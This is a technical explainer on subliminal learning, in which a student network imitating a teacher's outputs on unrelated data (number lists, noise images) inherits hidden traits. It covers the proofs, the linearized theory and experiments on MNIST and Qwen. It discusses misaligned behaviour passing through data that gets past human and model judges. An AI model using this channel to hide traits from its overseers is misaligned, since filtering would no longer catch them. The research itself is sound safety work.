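# When imitation on unrelated data moves a neural network toward its teacher's full function

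## The question and the two standard experiments

In subliminal learning, one neural network (the student) acquires a trait of another (the teacher) by training to copy outputs that have no evident connection with the trait. In the best-known case, a language model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model trained on those lists then tends to name the cat as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Several other groups have since restated their theorem and repeated their two main experiments. The procedures and figures here come from those later papers.

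The effect matters in practice because developers often train one model on the outputs of another. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, point out that a student could inherit a teacher's misaligned behaviour from data containing no misaligned output, which would make the inheritance hard to spot.

The usual explanation is geometric. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small imitation step moves the student's weights roughly in the teacher's direction, so the student also picks up other things the teacher has learned. How much this explains depends on how much such a step still helps after hundreds more, and on how it changes outputs the student never copied.

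### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, built from units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, and w is the list of all the weights.

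A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, and produces a list of numbers called its outputs. An image classifier has one output per class, and the class with the highest output is its answer. A language model has one output for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and these outputs determine the probability of each possible next token.

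Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from their targets. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient again and repeats:

new w = w − η × gradient

The constant η is the learning rate. Steps overshoot if it is too large, and training is very slow or stalls if it is too small. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through all the data is an epoch. Many of the experiments use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each weight. Fine-tuning is the same kind of training applied to an already trained network.

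Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of another network, the teacher, rather than the labels that ordinary supervised training takes from the data. The loss measures the gap between the two networks' outputs on the same input.

### The digit classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Kitkana and Arora use a plain network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and 13 outputs, for a total of about 270,000 weights. Ten of the outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9. The other three, called auxiliary outputs, have no assigned meaning and are not used to train the teacher.

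The experimenters give the teacher and student the same random starting weights. They train the teacher for five epochs on 50,000 labelled digits, with a loss that depends only on the ten class outputs. Then they generate 60,000 images of random noise, run the teacher on them, and train the student for five epochs to reproduce the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. The student's loss is the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Its training takes roughly 300 steps, with 1,024 images per step. The student never receives a picture of a digit, a label, or any of the teacher's class outputs. After training, the experimenters run the student on the 10,000 test digits and record its class outputs.

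It classifies an average of 55.28% of them correctly over 100 runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation is about 10 points, and single runs range from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.37% for a student that had not yet copied anything, in a similar but smaller network.

The result is less strange given that the auxiliary outputs and the class outputs are computed from the same hidden representation. The network's last layer consists of two linear readouts, a class head and an auxiliary head, and both take as input the 256 numbers that the last hidden layer produces. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, note that the teacher's training leaves the auxiliary head's weights at their initial values, but the auxiliary outputs still change because the hidden layers beneath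 them change. The three auxiliary outputs for each noise image, though meaningless in themselves, therefore carry some trace of what the teacher learned about digits. When the student changes its own hidden layers to match them, its class outputs change too, though this does not yet explain why they improve.

### The language model

Li and colleagues also ran the second standard experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. Their teacher was this model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They asked it 15,000 times to continue a short series of numbers. They kept only the 14,853 answers that consisted entirely of whole numbers between 0 and 999, with at most ten numbers per answer.

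The student is a fresh copy of the base model without the system prompt. It trains for ten epochs on up to 10,000 of these request-answer pairs, with a loss that counts only the answer. Training uses LoRA, which limits the weight update to a small fixed rank. This choice affects the outcome considerably. The experimenters then ask the student ten questions about favourite animals, 200 times each, and count the replies that contain the word "cat".

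The student says "cat" in 91.1% of replies, compared with 3.1% for the base model and 2.9% for a control student fine-tuned the same way on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt. The control shows that training on number lists does not by itself make a model say "cat" more often. Transfer, the strength of the effect, is the difference between the student and such a control.

Other groups use nearly the same procedure with a longer questionnaire. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask 50 questions, collect 100 replies to each, and report that some students go beyond naming the animal, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many students give their own name, "Qwen", when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet bring the teacher's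 favourite animal into replies to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. So although a high score is good evidence that the trait has transferred, a low score on one-word questions is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

Researchers can give the teacher its trait with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Cloud and colleagues obtained the effect with both methods, and much of the later work used prompted teachers.

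### What "unrelated" means

In these experiments, data counts as "unrelated" if it passes a check. Feng and colleagues require that it show little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or to a language model acting as judge. For number lists, the format filter excludes most references to the trait, since a row of integers has few ways to mention a cat. To catch some of the remaining ones, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, have another language model flag any sequence with a possible feline association, such as a 9 (for nine lives) or the run 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in character codes. The digit experiment needs no judge because the inputs are noise and the imitated outputs never had a meaning.

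Data that passes such a check still contains information about the trait. If the prompted and unprompted teacher produced every number list with the same probability, the student and its control would be training on samples from the same distribution and could not differ systematically. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the process as two stages, in which the trait first shifts the statistics of the teacher's outputs in ways a person can hardly discern, and the student then acquires the trait from many samples. The shift can also be detected by other means. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered the teacher's trait from the data by prompt optimization, an automated search over prompts.

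The signal does not seem to lie in the data's meaning, though. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect disappears after either paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers within the answers, even though a reader would find the shuffled list as meaningless as the original.

The label "unrelated" is more reliable for some types of data than for others. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose, and a filter removes answers that hint at the trait. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work still found subtle traces of the trait in such data, which judges and human readers could often detect. Prose can carry such traces more easily than numbers or noise can, which is one reason to build the theory on the two standard experiments.

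### Three claims about the student

The geometric explanation is about small changes in the weights, and it needs a way to say what such a change does to the outputs. Write w0 for the starting weights and d for a change in them. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at w0. It has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. For small d,

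f(w0 + d) = f(w0) + J d

holds to a good approximation. Linearized training treats the formula as exact for any d, however large, and never updates J. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, study networks in this form. The starting outputs stay fixed and all learning happens in the second term. The outputs are then linear in the weights, though usually still not in the inputs.

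A network with two weights shows how the approximation's error grows with the size of the weight change. Its hidden value is a·x and its output is a·b·x, with a = b = 1 at the start. For the input x = 1, the output is 1 and both entries of J are 1. If each weight increases by 0.1, the formula gives 1.2, while the true output is 1.21. If each increases by 1, the formula gives 3, while the true output is 4.

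Three claims are easy to confuse, though each can be true while the next is false: the first imitation step points toward the teacher's weights, training ends at the teacher's weights, and the student computes the teacher's function on inputs it never saw.

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues, as Brockers and colleagues restate it, covers a single step by a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. The angle between this step and the teacher displacement D (the teacher's weights minus the starting weights) is at most 90 degrees, so the step does not point away from the teacher. Kitkana and Arora stress that the theorem guarantees nothing about later steps, which start from weights the teacher never had.

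In the two-weight network, suppose the teacher has ended up at a = 1, b = 4, so that its output is 4x. The student starts at a = b = 1 and copies that output. Its first step raises both weights equally. The teacher's displacement is an increase in b alone, so the step points partly toward the teacher. But the two weights play symmetrical roles in the student's loss and stay equal throughout, so with a suitably small learning rate training ends at a = b = 2. The student's output then matches the teacher's for every input, although its weights are different. If the trait had been the hidden value a·x, imitation would have moved the student away from the teacher, because the teacher's hidden value is still x, as it was at the start, while the student's has become 2x.

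The same gap exists in the digit experiment. Training changes the teacher's class head, but the student's class head receives no gradient during imitation and keeps its initial weights. The student therefore cannot reach the teacher's weights, however long it trains. It still classifies digits with 55% accuracy, which means it has learned only part of the teacher's function.

Two networks with equal weights compute the same function if their inputs are also equal, but nearly equal weights don't guarantee nearly equal functions, because a few weights may matter far more than the rest. In the network that Brockers and colleagues use, the class head holds about 1% of the weights, and a student whose class head alone starts from fresh random values stays at chance accuracy no matter how many auxiliary outputs it copies. Li and colleagues make the general point that the distance between two sets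 of weights does not directly show how imitating one output affects another. In the prompted language model experiment, the student has exactly the teacher's weights before training, so D is zero, but it hardly ever names the cat because the teacher's preference comes from its prompt.

Outside toy examples, too, a network can match another's function without matching its weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Brockers and colleagues change far more, giving the student fresh random values in both hidden layers so that it shares only the two heads with the teacher. With enough auxiliary outputs, such students still classify digits well above chance, though less well than students with a fully shared start. The effect also appears when the student is a convolutional network. Because its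 architecture differs from the teacher's, most of its weights have no counterpart in the teacher.

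## Why one imitation step points toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that the first imitation step from a shared start never points away from the teacher, and later papers state this theorem in different ways. Brockers and colleagues write that the student's update has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's. The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. Madl (2026) writes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the step either moves the student toward the teacher or is orthogonal (at a right angle) to that direction. Kitkana and Arora write that the gradients for the imitation loss and the trait align at the shared start. Their version is stronger because it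 concerns the teacher's task as well as its weights, and it needs an extra assumption about how the teacher trained.

### The proof

Let f(w) be the list of all imitated outputs for a batch of inputs. In the digit experiment, a batch of 1,024 noise images with three auxiliary outputs each gives a list of 3,072 numbers, so the Jacobian J has 3,072 rows and about 270,000 columns. If D is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by J D to a good approximation. The student is still at w0, so J D is also the gap between the two networks' outputs. Take half the squared length of this gap as the loss. Its gradient at the start is −J^T J D, where J^T is J with rows and columns swapped. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

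first step = η J^T J D

The inner product of this step with D is

η D^T J^T J D = η ‖J D‖²

where ‖J D‖ is the length of the list J D. A squared length cannot be negative, which completes the proof. Nothing in it depends on what the outputs mean or where the inputs came from, which is why the argument applies to noise images as well as it does to digits.

For example, suppose the networks have two weights, the teacher has moved by D = (3, −1), and the student copies a single output whose gradient is (1, 1). The teacher's output has risen by 3 − 1 = 2, so the student's first step is 2η(1, 1). The inner product of this step with D is 4η, which is positive. The squared distance between student and teacher changes from 10 to 10 − 8η + 8η², so the student gets closer for any learning rate below 1. The best rate, 0.5, reduces the distance only from 3.16 to 2.83.

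### What each assumption does

The shared start makes the gap between the networks' outputs depend on D alone, and it gives the teacher's change and the student's gradient the same Jacobian. If the student starts elsewhere, with Jacobian K, the inner product becomes η (K D)·(J D + c), where c is the gap between the two networks' starting outputs. This is a product of two different vectors, so it can be negative. Brockers and colleagues work out one such case, in which random noise perturbs only the student's auxiliary head. The matrix that links the teacher's displacement to the student's step is then no longer symmetric, and with enough noise the step can point away from the teacher.

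When the teacher's displacement D is small, J D approximates the true change in the teacher's outputs. When D is large, the two can even have opposite signs. The network a·b·x from the previous section starts at a = b = 1. A teacher with a = b = −2 computes 4x, so a student that copies it raises both weights to increase its output, moving away from the teacher's weights. The error seems to be milder with real teachers. In Madl's digit classifiers, the cosine between the measured first step and the predicted one (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher's displacement grew. The cosine between the first step and D stayed within one percent of its predicted value for teachers trained for one to ten epochs.

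The student's step must also be small. The inner product is non-negative at any learning rate, but a step that is too long overshoots and leaves the student farther from the teacher than before. The student ends up closer if η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of J^T J, the greatest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. In the two-weight case λ is 2, so the limit on η is 1.

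The step must also be small for J to predict how the student's outputs change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested this kind of prediction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,000 training samples, they used gradients to calculate how far one step would shift a score for the trait, then took the step and measured the shift. They correlated each shift with how much more probable the teacher's trait prompt made the sample. The calculated and measured shifts gave almost identical correlations in all four settings, for example 0.182 and 0.183 for malicious responses in Qwen. This is only indirect evidence that the shifts agree, but a large error in the first-order calculation would probably have made the correlations differ. Only a prompt had altered these teachers, so the test bears on the size of the student's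 step and not on the teacher's displacement.

The loss doesn't have to be squared error. It has to be lowest where the student's outputs match the teacher's, and it has to be convex in the outputs, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The downhill direction in output space is then never more than 90 degrees from J D, so the inner product stays non-negative. Madl gives the general formula for small D, in which the first step is proportional to J^T H J D and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, H is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula.

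The proof also assumes a plain gradient step, whereas many of the experiments use Adam. Adam's first step keeps little of the gradient except its signs and moves every weight by about the same amount, so the guarantee can fail. For example, if the imitated output has gradient (3, 1) and D = (1, −2), the plain step is η(3, 1) and has inner product η with D, but Adam's first step is η(1, 1) and has inner product −η with D.

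Results differ on how much the optimizer matters. Madl found the same link between first step and transfer when training the digit classifier with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the theorem covers. In language models, Blank and colleagues found that SGD reached a comparably low imitation loss without transferring the trait, while Adam transferred it reliably. A large model can therefore take a first step in a permitted direction and go on to imitate successfully without showing a measurable effect.

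### When the inner product is zero

The inner product is zero exactly when J D = 0, meaning the teacher's displacement D leaves the imitated outputs unchanged to first order. The first-order step is then also zero. The teacher's outputs may still differ slightly from the student's because the network is nonlinear, and this difference produces a small step perpendicular to D.

Brockers and colleagues argue that random noise inputs almost never lead to this case, because the displacement would have to change the hidden representation of every noise image only in directions that the auxiliary head ignores. For a teacher altered only by its prompt, however, D is zero from the start.

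Far more often, only part of D is missing from the signal. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that a student cannot infer any component of D in the null space of J, the set of weight changes that leave the imitated outputs unchanged. In the digit experiment, the teacher's change to its class head lies in this null space because the class head does not affect the auxiliary outputs. Since one batch supplies at most 3,072 independent constraints on about 270,000 weights, most directions in weight space also have no first-order effect on the imitated outputs for that batch.

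### How closely the step points at the teacher

A non-negative inner product guarantees only that the angle is at most 90 degrees, and the angles Madl measured are close to that limit. Madl calls the cosine between the student's first step and D "coverage" and computes it over the hidden layers before the student has trained. For one kind of noise, with only fine detail in the images, coverage was 0.056, an angle of about 87 degrees. The student still learned to classify 82.5% of digits correctly. A cosine of 0.056 is small but much larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a space of about 267,000 hidden-layer weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002.

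Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage predicted the student's final accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95. The raw size of the inner product, which the proof shows to be non-negative, had a rank correlation of −0.10 with accuracy when the teacher displacement was scaled to length 1. The correlation for the length of the gradient was lower still, at −0.36. Some inputs produce a large first step that is mostly perpendicular to D, so the fraction of the step that lies along D predicts transfer better than the distance it covers in that direction.

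### Softmax outputs and sampled labels

A language model turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the total. Call the student's starting probabilities p and the teacher's q. When the loss is the KL divergence between them, its gradient with respect to the student's outputs is p − q. For small D,

q − p = F J D, with F = diag(p) − p p^T

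again to a good approximation. F is the Fisher matrix of the outputs, which describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in them. (The notation diag(p) means a matrix with p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) The first step is therefore η J^T F J D, a form that Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive for language models.

The step's inner product with D is η (J D)^T F (J D). For any list v with one number per token, v^T F v is the variance of those numbers when tokens occur with probabilities p. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem still holds. The variance is zero only if the outputs of all tokens shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

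But F does change the direction of the step, because the same shift in an output counts for more when the token's probability is uncertain than when it is near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues studied this change in direction where they knew D exactly. They froze the weights of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave each teacher its trait by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The student's own vector started at zero and was trained on the teacher's number lists. The vector's entries play the role of the weights here, so D is the teacher's vector.

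The first step aligned poorly with D. Chen and colleagues argue that J^T F J stretches some directions much more than others, so the step mostly follows the parts of D that strongly affect number lists. They tested this by applying a partial inverse of the matrix to the first step, and alignment with D improved greatly for all five traits they tried. Since they used the true vector to choose the settings of the inverse, the result supports the formula but doesn't provide a way to recover an unknown trait. Further training steps also undo much of the distortion.

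In the standard number experiment, the student receives one token at each position, sampled from the teacher's probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. As a training target, this token is a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. Over many samples these lists average to q, so the step is the same on average as with full probabilities, but any particular step also contains noise. Chen and colleagues show that, for N independently sampled tokens, the covariance of this noise is about J^T F J / N.

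This formula gives a rough idea of how often a step moves the student away from the teacher. Write V for (J D)^T F (J D), averaged over positions. Leaving out the factor η, the inner product of the step with D has mean V and standard deviation √(V/N), so the mean exceeds the standard deviation only when N is larger than 1/V. If V is 0.001, a step computed from a few hundred sampled tokens will quite often move the student away from the teacher, even though the theorem holds for the average step.

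### The teacher's own loss

Everything so far allows any small D, no matter how the teacher acquired it. Zhang and Chen present the theorem in this form and call it a local statement about the neighbourhood of the shared start. Other versions assume in addition that the teacher took exactly one gradient step on its own training loss. In that case D = −η_T g, where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss at w0 and η_T is the teacher's learning rate. To first order, the student's step changes the teacher's loss by

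g · (η J^T J D) = −(η/η_T) ‖J D‖²

which is never positive. So the student's step also lowers the loss that the teacher trained on, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order, even though the student has no access to that loss. Kitkana and Arora's wording, in which the trait and imitation gradients align, belongs to this version.

Li and colleagues derive the result for a teacher that takes one step on one labelled digit and a student that takes one step on one noise image. The student's class outputs for that digit either move in a direction that lowers the teacher's loss on it or do not move. If the teacher's step averages over many digits, the guarantee applies only to the average loss, so the student may get worse on some digits.

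Li and colleagues describe the single-step teacher as an idealization. Kitkana and Arora's teacher takes about 245 steps, and after that many D need not be parallel to the gradient at the start. The second guarantee then fails, as the two-weight case can show. Measure both weights from their starting values and let the teacher's loss be

(w1 − 3)²/6 + (w2 + 1)²

Many small gradient steps take the teacher to (3, −1), which is the D used above. With η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.2, 0.2). This step brings the student closer to the teacher, but it raises the teacher's loss, evaluated at the student's weights, from 2.5 to about 2.75. The loss rises because it is steepest in the second weight, which increased when it should have decreased. If the teacher had reached the same D in a single step with a learning rate of 1, the gradient of its loss at the start would have been (−3, 1), and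 the student's step would have lowered that loss by 0.4 to first order.

### From weights to traits

The same calculation works for any trait that depends smoothly on the weights. Let g now be the gradient of the trait at the starting weights. To first order, the teacher's displacement changes the trait by g·D, and the student's first step changes it by η (J g)·(J D). The theorem determines the sign of the student's change only in special cases, such as when g points along D. For other traits, the two changes can have opposite signs.

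In the two-weight case, suppose the trait is the value of the second weight alone. The teacher lowered that weight by 1, but the student's first step raises it by 2η. At the best learning rate, 0.5, the student gets as close to the teacher as one step can bring it, yet its second weight is +1 and the teacher's is −1. For a trait that depends on the first weight alone, the student moves in the teacher's direction, since the teacher raised that weight by 3 and the student raises it by 1. The student copies only one output, which depends on the sum of the two weights. The teacher raised that sum by 2, and gradient descent splits the increase equally between the student's weights, although the teacher raised one weight and lowered the other.

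Moving closer to the teacher's weights therefore does not guarantee that the student acquires a given trait. That depends on whether the weight changes that help the student match the imitated outputs also shift the trait in the same direction as it shifted in the teacher.

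## What full training recovers if the network stays linear

The results so far cover a single step, but the student in the digit experiment takes about 300. Linearized training makes the whole path easy to calculate, because the first-order formula is exact for both networks. Gradient descent from the shared start then takes the student to

w0 + P D

where P is the projection onto the row space of J. Each row of J is the gradient of one imitated output, and the row space contains every weight change that is a sum of multiples of these gradients. P D is the visible part of the teacher displacement. The rest, (I − P) D, changes none of the imitated outputs, and the student never acquires any of it.

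### The end point

Write s for the student's own displacement from w0, which is zero at the start. The gap between the two networks' imitated outputs is J (D − s), so with squared error each step adds η J^T J (D − s) to s. After k steps, the part of D still missing is

D − s = (I − η J^T J)^k D

The matrix J^T J has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches by a factor λ (the eigenvalue) without turning them. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the student has by then covered the fraction

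1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

of the teacher's displacement. This fraction stays at zero if λ is zero. If λ is positive, it tends to 1, as long as η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span the row space of J, so the student ends at P D.

The same conclusion follows without eigenvalues. Every step is a linear combination of J's rows, so the student stays in the row space, where only one point matches the teacher on the imitated outputs. Training in small batches leads to the same point, because each batch's rows are among the rows of J and the teacher's weights fit every batch exactly. The inequality for the first step also holds for every later step, so the student's distance from the teacher never grows.

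In the two-weight example from the previous section, the teacher has moved by D = (3, −1) and the student copies one output with gradient (1, 1). D splits into (1, 1), which lies along that gradient, and (2, −2), which is perpendicular to it. The student therefore ends at (1, 1), the point the best single step already reached. It is closer to the teacher than at the start, but the trait in its second weight is still reversed. Further training does not correct this because the student already reproduces the imitated output perfectly. The teacher's loss from that example, evaluated at the student's weights, has risen from 2.5 to 4.67.

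If the student also copies a second output, with gradient (1, −1), the two gradients span the whole plane. P D then equals D, and the student ends at exactly (3, −1).

### Earlier theories of distillation

The projection result comes from work on ordinary distillation. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) studied a linear classifier that learns from the probabilities of another linear classifier. They proved that a student with zero starting weights converges to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the training inputs. This span is the row space of J, because the gradient of a linear classifier's output with respect to its weights is the input. With at least as many examples as input dimensions, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the result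 for arbitrary starting weights w0 as w0 + P(w* − w0), where w* is the teacher's weights. This is the formula above with D written out.

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and gradient descent reaches the one in the span of the examples. Phuong and Lampert tested whether it matters which one a student ends up with. They trained students on 100 images of the digits 0 and 1, each with 784 pixels, then added random vectors perpendicular to all 100 images to the students' weights. The training loss didn't change, but students with larger additions disagreed with the teacher more often on new images. This is a concern for experiments that use Adam, because its rescaled steps generally leave the span. The student can then match the imitated outputs just as well and still end somewhere other than P D.

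Phuong and Lampert also proved that extra examples never increase the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, but they can still move a trait further from the teacher's. In the two-weight example, the student's second weight starts at 0 and the teacher's is −1, yet copying one output moves the student's to +1.

Very wide neural networks train almost like linear models, which links them to linear classifiers. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that the matrix J J^T, called the neural tangent kernel or NTK, stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Lee and colleagues showed that the weights of sufficiently wide networks stay close to the path they would follow under linearized training.

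Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, used this to apply the projection to distillation. Their student's final weight change is P times an "oracle" change, which would make the student's linearized network reproduce the teacher's outputs. The teacher can have different starting weights or even a different architecture, and then the oracle change has no particular relation to how the teacher's weights changed. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, D serves as the oracle change, so the student recovers part of the displacement that gave the teacher its trait.

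These results concern pure imitation. *Analysis of Knowledge Transfer in Kernel Regime* (Panahi, Rahbar and colleagues, 2022) instead studies a wide student that trains on both true labels and the teacher's hidden features. The student's outputs converge to a weighted average of the labels and the outputs implied by the teacher's features.

### The speed of learning in each direction

Along a direction with a small eigenvalue λ, the student covers half the distance to the teacher in about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. Since the largest eigenvalue limits η, the student progresses slowly along directions with much smaller eigenvalues. If η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, then after 300 steps the student has recovered 95% of D along a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of the largest, 26% at a thousandth and 3% at a ten-thousandth.

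Slow directions also contribute little to the loss, so a student can imitate well long before it has the trait. Suppose the second output in the two-weight example has gradient (0.1, −0.1) instead of (1, −1). The end point is still (3, −1), but the eigenvalues are now 2 and 0.02. With η = 0.5, the first step takes the student to (1.02, 0.98). This removes 96% of the imitation loss but moves the second weight the wrong way. That weight then falls slowly, turns negative at step 69 and reaches −0.90 after 300 steps. Something similar may explain why plain SGD could fit number lists without transferring the trait in Blank and colleagues' experiments, though their fine-tuning may not have been close to linear.

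J^T J and the kernel J J^T have the same positive eigenvalues, so the kernel literature describes these speeds too. Jacot and colleagues found that outputs converge fastest along the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. According to *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), the components with small eigenvalues take longer to learn and require more examples and wider networks.

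Chen and colleagues tested the predicted speeds in Qwen2.5-7B, using their method with a frozen model and a known teacher vector, which corresponds to D. They trained the student's vector for 10,000 steps on 500 number lists, with the teacher's full probabilities as targets. They grouped the directions by their eigenvalues in J^T F J, the matrix that replaces J^T J for softmax outputs. The student recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the group with the largest eigenvalues and 77% in the group with the smallest. Its vector had a cosine of 0.969 with the vector predicted by the linear formula. The main discrepancy was a slight lag in the slow directions.

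The test conditions favoured the theory. Chen and colleagues kept the teacher's vector short so that the model would respond almost linearly. The vector also has only 3,584 entries, and 500 lists were enough to recover it almost completely. In the digit experiment, 60,000 noise images with three auxiliary outputs each supply at most 180,000 independent gradients for about 270,000 weights. However long the student trains, it therefore can't recover any part of D that lies in the remaining directions, of which at least 90,000 are independent. We can't tell from this count how much of D lies in them.

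If the targets are sampled tokens instead of full probabilities, the student also fits the sampling noise. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the noise in the gradient averaged over N tokens has a variance of about λ/N. Full training divides this noise by λ, so its variance in the student's weights approaches 1/(Nλ). The directions the student learns most slowly, those with small λ, therefore end up the noisiest. Chen and colleagues found that prolonged training on a small fixed set of samples eventually moves the student farther from the teacher.

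### Outputs the student never copied

For an input x outside the imitation data, let J(x) be the Jacobian of the network's outputs at x, including any that the student never copies. The teacher's outputs minus those of the fully trained student are

J(x) (I − P) D

This error can be zero for a particular teacher because the missing part of D happens not to affect the outputs at x. It is zero for any D if the gradients of the outputs at x are linear combinations of the imitated outputs' gradients. The student then matches the teacher at x even if its weights remain far from the teacher's.

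For example, the network a·b·x from the first section has output gradient (x, x) at a = b = 1, so the gradients for all inputs are parallel. A student that copies the output for x = 1 alone will match the teacher for every x, although it recovers only the part of D along (1, 1). For the teacher at a = 1, b = 4, linearized training ends at a = b = 2.5, while the real network ends at a = b = 2. The linear theory therefore predicts the final function, 4x, correctly but the weights only roughly.

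This guarantee does not hold in the digit experiment, because the class head affects only the class outputs. Accuracy can still be good, because a classifier is right whenever the correct class has the highest output, even if the output values are inaccurate.

An equivalent formula gives the student's outputs without any mention of D. Full training changes the outputs at x by

J(x) J^T (J J^T)^{-1} × (teacher's imitated outputs − starting outputs)

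where J J^T is the NTK on the imitation data and J(x) J^T is the same kernel between x and the imitation data. (If J J^T has no inverse, its pseudoinverse takes that place.) Lee and colleagues derive this formula along with a version for unfinished training. Since the gap between the imitated outputs is J D, the formula reduces to J(x) P D, in agreement with the projection.

In the two-weight example, the second weight can be treated as an uncopied output with gradient (0, 1), while the student copies only the output with gradient (1, 1). The kernel between these two outputs is 1, the kernel of the copied output with itself is 2, and the teacher has raised the copied output by 2. The formula therefore gives a change in the second weight of 1 × ½ × 2 = 1, as before.

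### Measuring the visible part

Zhang and Chen calculated how much of a trait lies in the visible part of a teacher's displacement and compared the result with the transfer they observed. Their networks have ten outputs for MNIST digits and ten for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They trained a base network on 5,000 labelled images from each collection. The teacher was a copy that continued training on both tasks, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped and all digit labels correct. The student was another copy of the base network, trained only on digit images to match the teacher's ten digit outputs.

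The trait is the label swap, measured as the share of trouser and sandal test images that a network assigns to the other class. Normally trained networks do not confuse the two. Transfer in this experiment is the student's share divided by the teacher's.

To isolate the effect of the swap, Zhang and Chen take D to be the teacher's weights minus those of a control teacher, which had the same further training with correct labels. Let g be the gradient of the swap objective at the student's starting weights. They define the susceptibility χ (chi) as

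χ = (g · V) / (g · D), with V = J^T (J J^T + r I)^{-1} J D

To first order, the denominator of χ is the change in the trait that D produces. The numerator is the change that V produces, where V is the part of D that a student can reconstruct from the digit outputs. With one copied output in the two-weight example, χ is 1/3 for the first weight, −1 for the second and 1 for their sum. Because χ can be negative or greater than 1, it is not strictly a percentage.

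The ridge term r I adds a small constant r to the diagonal of J J^T. Without it, the calculation would divide by zero or near-zero eigenvalues, which either fails or magnifies rounding errors. The ridge term multiplies D's component along each direction by λ/(λ + r), where λ is that direction's eigenvalue. Components with eigenvalues far above r barely change, those with eigenvalues far below r shrink almost to zero, and V approaches P D as r approaches zero. Zhang and Chen typically set r to one millionth. The student's training has no ridge term, but stopping after k steps similarly shrinks components with eigenvalues well below about 1/(ηk).

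They compared two small convolutional networks, a narrow classifier with one hidden layer of four neurons, and a quantum network. The quantum network is a simulated circuit of ten qubits. Its adjustable gates act as weights, and its measurement probabilities provide the outputs.

| Network | Weights | χ from 16 digit images | χ from 5,000 digit images | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (two sizes) | 390 and 760 | near 0 | not given | near 0 |
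| Narrow classifier | 3,240 | 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.16 |
| Quantum | 540 | 0.73 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |

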